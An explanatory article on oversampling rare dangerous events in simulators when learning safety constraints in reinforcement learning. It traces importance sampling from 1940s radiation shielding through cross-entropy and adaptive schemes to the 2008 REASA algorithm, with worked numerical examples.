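# Using a simulator to oversample rare dangerous events when learning safety constraints in reinforcement learning

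## Why ordinary exploration rarely finds catastrophes

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Most of the trials take place in a simulator, a program that stands in for the world, and whoever runs it can set how often things go wrong. An agent that would normally encounter a serious accident once in several thousand trials can then encounter one in every other trial.

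Oversampling dangerous events in a simulator gives the agent far more accidents to learn from. But the simulated crash rate then no longer matches the real one, which engineers need to decide whether a robot is fit to use. Oversampling distorts estimates of an agent's performance and safety under real conditions, and the designers of every method of this kind have had to deal with this problem. They have done so in quite different ways.

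### A robot in a crowded room

*Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues, 2019) describes a task called Jam, in which a simulated robot must leave a square room by an exit in one corner as quickly as it can without hitting eight randomly moving obstacles. The *state* at any moment consists of the positions, speeds and directions of the robot and the obstacles. At each time step the robot takes one of 15 *actions*, each combining one of five steering angles with one of three changes of speed. The simulator then works out the next state, partly by chance, and returns a numerical *reward*. Rewards tied to the robot's distance from the exit add up to about 85 over a successful crossing, reaching the exit adds another 10, and each collision subtracts 50. A run lasts at most 100 steps.

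A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. One simulated run from a starting state is a *rollout*. The *value* of a policy is the total reward that it earns on average under natural conditions, with later rewards usually discounted:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the starting state, r₁ is the reward for the first step, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all random outcomes. In ordinary exploration, the agent tries actions, observes the results, estimates which actions lead to more reward, shifts its policy towards them and tries again. Every event occurs at its *natural probability*, the rate at which it would occur where the robot will eventually work.

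The 50-point penalty leaves the robot free to trade collisions for speed. With a small penalty, a fast and careless policy may score best; with a very large one, the robot may learn to avoid obstacles and never reach the exit. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) keeps danger in a separate account. ("Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action.) Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. In the notation of Maeda and colleagues, the problem is to

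maximise E[R] subject to E[D] ≤ c

where R is the total reward of a rollout, D is its total danger, and c is a limit that the designer sets. Suppose that a collision counts as one unit of danger and ends the run. Then, discounting aside, E[D] is the probability that a run ends in a collision, and a limit of c = 0.001 allows one collision in a thousand crossings.

Both averages are taken over the starting positions and obstacle movements that the robot will really encounter. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) points out that a policy that satisfies a CMDP has no stated probability of safety from any particular starting state. Because the limit applies only to the average, a robot could crash half the time from one starting position in a thousand, never crash from the others, and still be within the limit.

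### The arithmetic of rare events

The obvious way to check whether a policy keeps to the limit is direct Monte Carlo estimation, which means running the policy n times, counting the crashes and dividing by n. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes this method as inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare.

If a catastrophe has a probability of 0.001 on each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of getting through n steps without one is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 10% at about n = 2,300, so the agent needs about 2,300 steps for a 90% chance of encountering the catastrophe at least once.

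An agent can learn from one catastrophe that such events happen, but very little about how often. The formulas in *Monte Carlo simulation*, a manual page for the statistics library OpenTURNS, imply that the typical relative error is about 1/√(np) when a small probability p is estimated from n independent trials. An error of 10% therefore requires a sample with about 100 catastrophes, which means 100,000 trials at p = 0.001. The estimate will still be off by more than 10% about one time in three, because 10% here is one standard error. Halving the error takes four times as many trials.

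Often the sample contains no catastrophe at all. Drug researchers face the same problem when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives their rule of thumb that if n patients show no event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. The 3 comes from finding the event probability p at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for samples of more than about 30. A thousand clean runs therefore leave open a crash rate of up to 0.003, three times the limit in the example, and a policy that crashes once in a thousand runs on average has a 37% chance of producing such a record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the methods for detecting the event were. This applies to robots too, because a simulator that does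 not register some crashes can make an unsafe policy look safe.

| Natural probability per trial | Trials for a 90% chance of one event | Trials to estimate it to within 10% (one standard error) | Clean trials needed for a 95% upper bound at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 million | 100 million | 3 million |

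It matters whether a "trial" is a step or a whole run. If a run has 100 steps, a crash risk of 0.001 per step means that nearly one run in ten ends in a crash, which is too many. If the 0.001 limit applies to whole runs instead, 100,000 trials can take up to ten million steps. The steps of a single run can't be counted as independent trials, because a robot that is near an obstacle on one step is usually still near it on the next.

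Rare events distort estimates of reward as well as of danger. Suppose a robot normally earns 95 points for a crossing, but in one run in a thousand it is wrecked and loses 100,000 points. The true average is about −5. After 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that no wreck has occurred and the estimate is 95; if two wrecks have occurred, the estimate is about −105. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) gives examples of such events: a gust of wind that rolls a robot over, a failed link in a computer network, and sudden turmoil in a financial market. At their natural probability, these events may occur too rarely for the learner to estimate value accurately, even though they account for much of that value.

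In his master's thesis, also titled *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank (2009) adds that errors in the estimated probabilities of the next state do more harm than errors in estimated rewards. He relies on earlier work by Mannor and colleagues, who found that an error in the rewards changes the value estimate proportionally, while an error in the probabilities changes it in a strongly nonlinear way, because the agent applies the same probabilities again at every later step of its prediction. Frank also describes how ordinary training wastes time. A program that schedules lifts soon learns to run them well when they all work, then spends most of its training repeating what it has already learned until a lift breaks down.

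### Why longer training does not solve the problem

The figures so far assume a fixed policy. During training the policy changes, and if training goes well, dangerous events become rarer. A robot that crashes in one run in ten produces about 100 crashes in 1,000 runs. Once it has improved to one crash in a thousand runs, the same 1,000 runs produce about one. Crash data therefore become scarce just when the remaining crashes are the unusual ones, and a neural network that continues training on safe runs can also forget what it learned from earlier catastrophes. This applies to dangers the agent can influence, such as collisions. Frank, Mannor and Precup consider only events that occur independently of the agent's actions, such as gusts of wind, which are rare from the start and don't become rarer as the agent improves.

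Many methods for CMDPs also have to check safety repeatedly. Constrained policy optimization, for instance, starts from a safe policy and searches nearby for a better one that is still safe, so it has to assess the danger again at each update. According to Maeda and colleagues, there are usually several dozen updates on a simple simulated task and several thousand on harder ones, such as those with a simulated humanoid body. If every check used the 100,000 trials calculated above, a few dozen updates would take millions of trials and a few thousand would take hundreds of millions. Calculating the danger instead of sampling it is impractical in a room like Jam, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the length of the run and the number of moving obstacles.

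Checking with fewer trials can distort training. One common approach to CMDPs, described by Kushwaha and colleagues, subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of danger, raising λ when measured danger is above the limit and lowering it when measured danger is below. Suppose the limit is 0.001, the true crash rate is twice that, and each update uses 100 runs. About 82% of batches will contain no crash, so the rule will lower the penalty even though the policy exceeds the limit. In the other 18%, the measured rate will be at least 0.01, ten times the limit, and the penalty will jump. These errors would cancel out over enough updates if the policy stayed fixed, but it keeps changing as the agent trains against the wrong penalty.

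Outside a simulator, the more basic difficulty is that learning from 100 catastrophes means having 100 real ones. Kushwaha and colleagues mention torque limits on a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can damage the hardware beyond repair, so the constraint has to hold during learning and not just afterwards. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) also treats meeting constraints during learning as a requirement for practical use, particularly when a system tunes itself while operating. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) give the danger of real-world tests during development as a reason to use simulation.

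### What a simulator can change

Here, a simulator is a program that returns a sampled next state for any given state and action. Nobody gets hurt in it, and it runs faster and costs less than most real trials. But speed alone makes the 100,000 trials feasible only in the easier cases. Maeda and colleagues argue that a good simulator is particularly important when the event to avoid is a rare catastrophe, because learning what causes the accident, not just how often it happens, takes an immense number of samples. An engineer can also intervene in a simulator, which is a greater advantage than its speed.

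Theorists call a program of this kind a "generative model". Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues (2021), in *Reconnaissance for Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, use the term in this sense when they assume access to a generative model, "e.g. a simulator", that can preferentially sample rare and dangerous events. Elsewhere in machine learning, a generative model is a neural network that has learned to produce new examples, such as pictures, that resemble its training data. A *learned world model*, which is a neural network trained on recorded data and then used as the simulator, fits both senses. An ordinary physics simulator, with equations written by hand, fits only the theorists' sense.

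An engineer can change the state in which a run starts, the probability of later events, and conditions that stay fixed throughout the run, such as wind or friction. Starting runs close to an obstacle makes danger common because it skips the long uneventful approach, but the resulting crash rate applies only to those starting positions, which the robot may seldom reach in ordinary use. Raising the probability of a gust from 1 in 1,000 steps to 1 in 10 produces a hundred times as many gusts, so a plain average over the runs gives them a hundred times too much influence. The engineer can correct this by multiplying each sample by an importance weight, which is its natural probability divided by its probability in the simulator. Making the floor slippery makes a small steering error more likely to end in a crash, but the average then describes only robots on slippery floors. Estimating the crash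 rate in a real building requires knowing how often its floors are that slippery.

Changing the starting state distorts the estimates least, because the simulator still follows the natural probabilities after the start. The estimated danger from a particular state remains correct, and only the average over states needs correcting. However, a starting state can be too close to danger. In Jam, Maeda and colleagues removed obstacles that entered the three corners without an exit, because otherwise the robot could end up where no action would avoid a collision. An agent can learn from such a state that it should have avoided getting there, but it can't learn how to escape.

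Changes to the odds or to the fixed conditions are harder to correct for. Frank notes that in most complex systems the engineer cannot set the probability of an accident directly and can only adjust parameters that influence it. For example, an engineer can reduce friction by a tenth, but it is not always straightforward to calculate how much more often the robot will then fall. Without the altered odds, the engineer cannot calculate the importance weights.

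## Before 2008: making rare events common and correcting the estimate

Importance weights are older than reinforcement learning. Physicists and mathematicians worked them out in the late 1940s to calculate how much radiation gets through a shield. As *Rare event simulation in radiation transport* explains, a particle is very unlikely to penetrate a good shield, but there are so many particles that even a tiny fraction getting through may be an unacceptable dose. A simulation that uses the particles' natural odds spends nearly all its time on particles that the shield stops. *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling* (2022) cites a 1949 work by Gerald Goertzel on "importance functions" for particle problems and a 1950 report on shielding by Goertzel and Herman Kahn. Kahn credited Goertzel with the name "importance sampling".

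*Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations* (1953) presents importance sampling as one of three ways to get the same accuracy from a smaller sample. Few theorems about the best way to sample existed at the time. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, described importance sampling together with "Russian roulette and splitting", in which the program drops unpromising particles at random and copies promising ones. Engineers later applied importance sampling to queues and communication networks, where rare events include overflowing buffers and wrongly transmitted bits. Frank notes that such events often have probabilities of one in a million or one in a billion. Owen and Zhou (2020), in *The Square Root Rule for Adaptive Importance Sampling*, also list uses in finance, reliability and computer graphics.

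### Drawing from one distribution and averaging over another

Suppose that a simulated run has outcome x with natural probability p(x), and that this outcome costs h(x). The average cost under natural conditions is

μ = Σ p(x) h(x)

where the sum covers every possible outcome. Now let the simulator draw outcomes from a *proposal distribution* q instead. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

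μ = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

The second sum is an average over outcomes drawn from q, with each cost multiplied by its importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). An engineer can therefore run the simulator n times at the altered odds, multiply each cost by its weight, and average the n results. This estimate equals μ on average, provided q(x) is positive wherever p(x)h(x) is not zero.

Suppose a robot crashes in one run in a thousand. If a crash costs 1,000 and any other run costs 1, the true average cost is 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.999. At the natural odds, the variance of a single run's cost (its average squared distance from the mean) is about 997. Estimating the average cost with a standard error of 10% of its true value takes about 25,000 runs.

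Now suppose the engineer makes the robot crash in half of the simulated runs. A crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so its weighted cost is 2. An uneventful run has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, and its weighted cost is also 1.998. The two results are almost equal, and their average is 1.999. The variance falls to about one millionth, so a single run gives a good estimate.

Without the weights, the same simulator gives an average cost of 500.5, about 250 times too high. An agent trained on this figure would give up a lot of speed to avoid an accident it will rarely encounter.

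| Simulated crash probability q | Weighted cost of a crash | Weighted cost of an uneventful run | Variance per run | Runs for a 10% standard error | Average cost without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (natural) | 1,000 | 1 | 997 | 25,000 | 1.999 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.11 | 7.1 | 180 | 100.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.998 | 0.000001 | 1 | 500.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 99.9 | 97 | 2,400 | 990 |
| 0.9999 | 1.0001 | 9,990 | 10,000 | 250,000 | 999.9 |

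Too much oversampling makes even the corrected estimate less precise. Uneventful runs account for half of the true average cost, but at q = 0.99 they are rare in the sample, and the variance rises back to about 97. At q = 0.9999, the engineer needs ten times as many runs as with no oversampling.

The estimate can also look much more reliable than it is. At q = 0.99, a batch of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing only crashes. Every weighted cost in the batch is then 1.01, so the measured variance is zero even though the estimate is half the true value. Booth (2006) recalls a similar problem in shielding calculations. In 1978 his group leader asked him why one biasing method, the exponential transform, sometimes gave wildly unreliable results although the estimated variances looked good. The method was known as a "dial an answer" technique because the result seemed to depend on the parameter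 value the user chose.

The condition on q rules out simulating only crashes. If every simulated run ended in a crash, every weighted cost would be exactly 1, and the estimate would omit the remaining 0.999 no matter how many runs were made. With continuous quantities such as wind speed, a proposal that makes extreme values rarer than they naturally are can give the estimate infinite variance, even though it never excludes those values. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, describes importance sampling as more complicated than other ways of reducing variance, noting that it can make an intractable problem easy when done well but can also make the variance infinite.

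### The ideal proposal and the cross-entropy method

The simulator did so well at q = 0.5 because crashes and uneventful runs contribute almost equally to the average cost, 1 and 0.999 respectively. In general, the best proposal draws each outcome in proportion to its contribution:

q\*(x) = p(x) |h(x)| / Σ p(x) |h(x)|

If no cost is negative, the denominator is μ. The weighted cost p(x)h(x)/q\*(x) is then μ for every outcome the simulator can draw, so the variance is zero and one run gives μ exactly. In the crash example, q\* is 1/1.999, or about 0.50025. If some outcomes are gains and others are losses, even the best proposal leaves some variance.

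To set the simulator to q\*, the engineer has to know μ, the number the simulation is meant to estimate. A rough approximation of q\* still helps a great deal, as the row for q = 0.1 shows. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) surveys the continuing research on the best proposals for different purposes.

The ideal simulator also depends on what the engineer wants to estimate. To estimate only the crash probability, the engineer counts a crash as 1 and an uneventful run as 0. The best simulator for this crashes the robot in every run, and the engineer multiplies each crash by 0.001. At q = 0.5, estimating the crash probability to within 10% takes 100 runs, compared with 100,000 at natural odds, but that is still 100 times as many as estimating the average cost takes. A constrained problem requires estimates of both average reward and average danger, and a proposal that is ideal for one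 will usually not be ideal for the other.

The *cross-entropy method* approaches the ideal in rounds. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) illustrates it with a network of five links between points A and B. Each link has a random length, with an average between 0.1 and 0.4, and the task is to estimate the probability that the shortest route is at least 2 long. The probability is about 1 in 75,000, so a thousand samples drawn with those averages would probably contain no such case.

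The program therefore starts with an easier target:

1. It draws 1,000 samples and keeps the 10% with the longest shortest routes. In the first round, these are the ones above 0.575.
2. It calculates the average length of each link in these samples, using importance weights to correct for the settings that produced them.
3. It uses these averages as the settings for the next round, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches 2.

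Over five rounds, the program mainly lengthened the links that matter, raising the average length of the first from 0.25 to 1.69 but that of the third only from 0.1 to 0.129. A final 100,000 samples gave a probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with an estimated relative error of 3%, in about three seconds. Plain simulation needed 100 million samples and well over an hour and a half to reach similar accuracy.

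Cross-entropy measures how far one distribution is from another. In each round, the method looks for the settings that bring the simulator closest to the ideal proposal for the current threshold. It searches only within a family of distributions that the engineer has chosen, and this family usually does not contain the ideal proposal. In the example, link lengths always follow exponential distributions, so some samples will have short routes whatever the settings.

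### Why weights get out of hand over long runs

The probability of a robot's whole run is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each step that follows (Rose, Mair and Garrahan, 2020, *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*). The weight of the run is therefore also a product, with one factor for each step at which the engineer has changed the probabilities.

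In the earlier example, the engineer raises the probability of a gust of wind from 0.001 to 0.1 per step. A step with a gust then has a weight of 0.01, and a step without one has a weight of 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. The second weight is close to 1, but the weights multiply over a run, so 100 steps without a gust have a combined weight of 1.11¹⁰⁰, or about 34,000.

Under natural conditions, about 90% of runs of this length contain no gust, but in the simulator only about one in 38,000 contains none. A typical simulated run has ten gusts and a weight of about 10⁻¹⁶, so it adds almost nothing to the estimate. Runs with at most one gust make up 99.5% of natural runs, yet a batch of 1,000 simulated runs has a 72% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate will then be far too low. If the batch does include a run without gusts and every run has the same cost, that single run makes the estimate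 about 34 times too high. The weights still give the right answer on average, but nobody can run the simulator often enough to benefit from that.

A smaller increase works much better. Raising the probability to only 0.01 per step produces at least one gust in 63% of runs, compared with 10% at the natural rate, and no run has a weight above 2.5. Engineers choosing a rate for long runs should therefore consider the number of events per run as well as the rate per step.

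The lecture notes *Monte Carlo methods* describe the same problem for distributions with many dimensions. The error is still inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, but in their example the constant factor grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Later work on testing trained policies avoids part of the problem by weighting states instead of whole runs.

### Weights in temporal-difference learning

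*Temporal-difference learning* is a common way for an agent to estimate value without waiting for a run to end. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, the agent corrects its estimate V for the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a small step size, and V(s′) stands in for all the rewards after the next state, so the agent can learn from one step at a time.

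Doina Precup, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh brought importance weights into this kind of learning in 2000. According to Frank and colleagues, the three used data from one policy to evaluate another. The weight is the probability of the chosen action under the policy being evaluated, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. If those probabilities are 10% and 40% for a sharp turn, its weight is 0.25. The agent multiplies r + γV(s′) by this weight before comparing it with V(s).

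These weights correct for the agent's choices, while events in the environment still occur with their natural probabilities. Frank points out that Precup and her co-authors used the weights to let the agent learn about a policy it was not following, not to reduce variance. Oversampling gusts of wind also requires weights that correct for the environment's response.

### Adjusting the odds after every step

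Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja (2006), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling Technique for Markov Chains Using Stochastic Approximation*, adjusted the environment's odds during the simulation and used one-step weights to correct for the changes. They worked with a *Markov chain*, a system that moves at random from state to state without an agent choosing actions. A robot with a fixed policy fits this description. Each move from x to y has a natural probability p(x→y) and a nonnegative cost g(x,y). J(x) is the average total cost from state x until the run ends. If a crash ends the run and has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0, J(x) is the probability of crashing from x.

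The ideal proposal for a single step is

q\*(x→y) = p(x→y) [g(x,y) + J(y)] / J(x)

Suppose that a robot at a doorway has a 1% chance of drifting towards an obstacle. If it does, it has a 10% chance of crashing. Otherwise it reaches open floor, where it has a 0.01% chance of crashing. Its total chance of crashing is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011. Drifting towards the obstacle accounts for 0.001 of this, or about 91%, so the ideal simulator makes the robot drift that way in 91% of runs. But the engineer can't calculate this figure without knowing the chance of a crash from both places.

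Earlier adaptive schemes estimated this danger in batches. *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* (2018) traces them back to Booth's work on particle transport, which Kollman and colleagues continued. These schemes simulate many complete runs from every state, estimate J from the weighted results, put the estimates into the formula for q\*, and repeat with the new odds. Under certain conditions, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But the weight of each complete run is a product over all its steps, which causes the problems described above.

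Ahamed and colleagues instead update both the estimate and the odds after every step from x to y:

J(x) ← (1 − a) J(x) + a [g(x,y) + J(y)] · p(x→y)/q(x→y)

q(x→y) ← p(x→y) [g(x,y) + J(y)] / J(x)

The step size a lies between 0 and 1. The program keeps the new probability of the move above a small minimum, because a move that almost never occurs in the simulator could otherwise have a very large weight. It then rescales the probabilities of all moves from x so that they sum to 1.

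The update for J resembles temporal-difference learning and uses the weight of only one step. On average, this weight exactly cancels the change in the odds. Ahamed and colleagues proved that, with suitably decreasing step sizes, J converges to the true value even though the simulator's odds keep changing. Those odds affect how noisy the estimates are and how quickly they converge, but not the final value.

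They tested the method on two queues in series, estimating the probability that the total number of waiting customers reaches a threshold before both queues are empty. For a threshold of 12, the probability is 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹. Starting from the natural odds, their method estimated this in about half a second. Neither the batch method nor the basic cross-entropy method had converged after two hours. The cross-entropy program simulated about 385 million runs in that time, but none reached the threshold, so it had no examples to learn from.

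Both of the other methods found the right answer within about a second when they started from odds under which the queues tend to grow. At a threshold of 50, though, the cross-entropy method returned 3.11 × 10⁻⁵² with a narrow confidence interval, about half the correct value of 6.03 × 10⁻⁵². Ahamed and colleagues did not test the best available versions of the cross-entropy method, since they left out refinements that de Boer had used to handle queueing networks with over a million states.

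Their own method can also go wrong if the estimates change too quickly. With a threshold of 25 and step sizes from 0.2 to 0.7, the results were correct and almost identical. With a step size of 0.98, the estimates were usually too low and occasionally jumped because, as in the crash example at q = 0.99, the simulator seldom produced the outcomes with large weights.

Robot simulators seldom meet this method's requirements. The engineer must know the natural probability of every move and be able to change it. The program must also store an estimate of J for every state. Even a network of five queues has about 3.2 million states at a threshold of 50, and Ahamed and colleagues found that storing them all made their method difficult to use. In a room like Jam, the positions and speeds of the robot and eight obstacles vary continuously, so no table can list every state. Frank and colleagues considered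 such full knowledge and control hard to achieve in practice, and in 2008 they proposed an algorithm that controls only the rate of the rare event.

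## 2008: a simulator with one adjustable accident rate

Few simulators let an engineer read and rewrite the probability of every move, as the 2006 scheme requires, but many have a single setting for how often something goes wrong, such as how often a gust of wind arrives. Frank and colleagues designed an algorithm that needs only this setting, called rare-event adaptive stochastic approximation (REASA). It estimates the value of a fixed policy under natural conditions, even though accidents are much more frequent in the simulator.

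### Normal steps and accidents

In their model, each step is either normal or an accident:

p(s′|s,a) = ε(s) · g(s′|s) + [1 − ε(s)] · f(s′|s,a)

Here ε(s) is the natural probability of an accident in state s. If no accident occurs, the next state follows the normal dynamics f, which depend on the agent's action a. If one occurs, the next state follows the accident dynamics g, which do not depend on the action.

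The engineer does not have to know f or g, and cannot change them. To use REASA, the engineer needs the true ε(s), a simulator in which it can be replaced with another rate ε̂(s), and a list of the accident states. Frank and colleagues suggest that the true rate might be the known average rate of random failures in a network, or the tail probability of a distribution, such as the share of wind speeds above some threshold.

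Normal steps and accidents must never lead to the same state. The engineer can ensure this by labelling "fallen in a gust" and "fallen after a bad turn" as different states, even if the robot is lying in the same place.

An event also has to matter before it counts as rare in their sense. Their definition has three conditions:

1. Normal dynamics never lead to the accident states, whatever the agent does.
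2. The environment can force the agent into them.
3. For the policy being evaluated, leaving accidents out of the model greatly changes the value of at least one state.

The third condition excludes infrequent events that don't noticeably affect value. It also means the same accident can be a rare event for one policy but not for another. A broken link is serious in a communications network with no spare routes but minor in one with many.

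### How the program sets the rate

The value of a state is the sum of two contributions, V(s) = T(s) + U(s). The accident contribution T(s) is ε(s) multiplied by the average of r + γV(s′) over accidents. The normal contribution U(s) is 1 − ε(s) multiplied by the same average over normal steps. REASA estimates both as it goes along:

1. It starts with ε̂ = 1/2 in every state.
2. The policy chooses an action. The simulator produces an accident with probability ε̂(s) and draws the next state from g if there is one, or from f if there is not.
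3. The program calculates the importance weight w, which is ε/ε̂ after an accident and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) after a normal step.
4. It updates the value estimate: V(s) ← V(s) + α[w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)].
5. After an accident, it moves its estimate of T(s) towards ε(r + γV(s′)). After a normal step, it moves U(s) towards (1 − ε)(r + γV(s′)).
6. It sets ε̂(s) to |T(s)| / (|T(s)| + |U(s)|), but never below a small number δ or above 1 − δ.

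Step 5 needs no importance weight, because the program averages accidents and normal steps separately and multiplies each average by its natural probability.

Suppose that accidents have a natural probability of 0.001 in some state, and that r + γV(s′) is −5,000 after an accident and 10 after a normal step. T is then −5, U is 9.99, and the value of the state is 4.99. At the initial rate of 1/2, an accident has a weight of 0.002 and a weighted result of −10, while a normal step has a weighted result of 19.98. The average is 4.99, which matches the value of the state. The formula in step 6 then changes the rate to 5/14.99, or about one third.

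In this example, the variance of a single result is about 25,000 at the natural accident rate, 225 at a rate of 1/2, and 200 at a rate of 1/3. It can't fall to zero here, because accidents reduce the value and normal steps increase it, so their weighted results can never be equal. Even if every result were positive, some variance would usually remain, because the program can't control which accident or normal step occurs.

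In his thesis, Frank describes this rate as optimal. That is true if accidents in a given state all have one result and normal steps all have another, but not in general. The rate that minimises the variance of a single update depends on the root-mean-square size of the results, which gives extra weight to extreme ones. Suppose that 99 accidents in 100 carry no penalty and the other carries a penalty of 500,000. The average is still 5,000 and the formula still gives one third, but the best rate is now 83%, at which the variance is less than half what it is at one third. Frank comes close to this point when he notes that if rewards are random, their variance may also be important to consider.

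A similar problem arises if gains and losses cancel. If normal steps are equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10, U is zero and the formula pushes the accident rate to its upper limit. Frank found that setting δ to a tenth of the smallest natural accident rate worked well in practice. With ε = 0.001, this limits the weight of an accident to 10, but a normal step at the upper limit has a weight of nearly 10,000. The limits therefore keep the variance finite, but it can still be large.

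The full algorithm also passes each correction back to recently visited states, using *eligibility traces*. These are numbers that rise when the agent visits a state and then fade by a factor of γλ per step, where λ is between 0 and 1. REASA also multiplies the traces by the importance weight, so unless λ is zero, the weights of successive steps multiply together, as in the long runs described earlier. The fading limits this effect.

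### What the proofs cover

Frank and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true values under the policy when a table stores one value per state. They assumed that the step sizes shrink at a suitable pace and that the states do not split into separate groups in which the agent could remain forever. The rate ε̂(s) also converges to the rate in the formula if that rate lies between δ and 1 − δ.

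According to Frank's thesis, REASA without eligibility traces is a special case of the 2006 scheme. The earlier proof requires only bounded weights, which δ ensures, so a badly chosen rate does not change the value REASA converges to.

For larger problems, the program describes each state by a list of features and estimates its value as a weighted sum of them. This version uses one accident rate for the whole environment, because specifying one for each state would be impractical. Frank and colleagues proved that it converges to the same estimates as ordinary temporal-difference learning. Those estimates may be wrong if the features are too coarse, and importance weights don't correct this error.

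Neither proof bounds how long convergence takes. Some earlier methods are guaranteed to converge exponentially, but Frank explains that the usual argument does not apply to REASA because it requires the simulator's odds to settle at a point with zero variance, and REASA has no such point. In practice, he found that the accident rate quickly approached its best value and then oscillated around it.

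The paper also analyses bias and variance, building on the work by Mannor and colleagues. To keep this manageable, Frank and colleagues assume that

- every state has the same accident rate;
- after an accident, the system resumes from the state it was in before;
- rewards for moving to normal states are similar wherever the move starts;
- errors in the estimated accident probabilities and rewards average zero;
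- errors in the normal part of the model are negligible by comparison, because only about εN of N natural steps are accidents.

They say that the analysis would be possible without the first three assumptions, only more tedious. The second assumption fits a network link that engineers repair, but not a robot wrecked by a fall. The last becomes less accurate as oversampling increases, since every extra accident replaces a normal step. They argue intuitively that REASA reduces bias and variance, but don't calculate a bound. They expect errors in the normal part to increase, "but not by much", and leave measuring the bias and variance to future work. Frank adds that REASA helps only if accidents contribute much more to the variance than normal steps do.

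### Random chains and a communications network

The first experiment used randomly generated Markov chains with ten normal states and one rare state. From each normal state, the system could move to seven other normal states or, with a probability of 0.001, to the rare one. An ordinary move earned about 1 point and a move to the rare state about 10,000. Frank and colleagues rewarded the rare event instead of penalizing it because their comparison included the 2006 scheme, which cannot handle negative rewards.

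The results are averages over 70 runs. For each step of REASA, ordinary temporal-difference learning received 2,300 real steps, enough for a 90% chance of encountering the rare event. REASA still produced smaller errors. Its results were almost indistinguishable from those of the 2006 scheme, which had full control of the odds.

Over the 5,000 steps of the comparison, ordinary learning had about 11.5 million moves and should have encountered the rare event about 11,500 times. REASA should have encountered it only about 1,400 times, since the formula gives a best rate of roughly 27% with these rewards. REASA's advantage must therefore have come from steadier updates, not from seeing more rare events. At the natural odds, most results are around 27, but the rare event gives about 10,000. At the adjusted rate, the weighted result is about 37 whether or not the rare event occurs, which is close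 to the true value.

The second experiment was more realistic. A program had to maintain a communications network linking ten North American cities for ten years. Delivering traffic earned $1,000 a day per unit of traffic per mile, while failing to deliver it cost $200,000 an hour. A 12-hour interruption therefore cost as much as the same traffic earned in about six and a half years. The network was a tree with nine links and no spare routes, so any broken link cut off part of the network. Each link failed about once every 1,460 days and stayed down for about 12 hours.

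The policy was a simple rule that added capacity whenever a link reached 90% of its limit. Frank and colleagues estimated its value using 270 yes-or-no features of the network, such as whether a given link was broken. REASA's estimate settled quickly. The estimate from ordinary learning varied widely and took longer runs to reach the same value. REASA saved considerable time because each run simulated a decade, with a new routing calculation for every day.

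The discount factor helps explain the difference. At 0.95 per day, a loss 60 days away counts for less than 5% of an immediate one, so the value of the starting network depends mostly on the first two months. At the natural rate, only about three runs in ten have a failure in that time. REASA learned to make at least one link fail on 15.5% of days, or about one failure per link every 54 days. At that rate, almost every run has a failure in the first two months.

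Frank and colleagues give the natural rate, the daily probability of at least one failure, as 0.00896, but nine links that each fail once in 1,460 days give about 0.0061. The published figure would be correct if each link failed once in 1,000 days. The two methods reached the same value, so they presumably used the same rate, whichever it was. If the simulator had used the lower rate and the weights the higher one, REASA would have overstated the cost of failures by almost half.

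The figure of 54 days also shows how a simple change can alter more than the accident rate. Suppose an engineer produces failures on 15.5% of days by making every link less reliable. Two or more links will then fail together on about 7% of the days with a failure, compared with 0.3% under natural conditions. This changes the accident dynamics g, and the weight ε/ε̂ does not correct for that change. To keep g unchanged, the simulator must first decide whether a failure occurs and then draw the broken links in their natural proportions.

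The network experiment used λ = 1, so the importance weights multiplied from day to day. With the published rates, each day without a failure has a weight of 1.17. After 30 such days in a row, a trace has grown to about 26 times its original size, even after discounting, and a simulated decade contains three or four stretches of that length. Learning may have remained stable because the step size started at only 1/32,768. Frank and colleagues chose such a small step size because single rewards could be as low as minus ten million.

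### A wrong accident rate

REASA takes the true accident rate from the engineer and never checks it. If the engineer enters 0.001 and the true rate is 0.003, the program understates the contribution of accidents about threefold. More simulation makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. In the earlier example, the program would report 4.99 for a state whose true value is −5.03.

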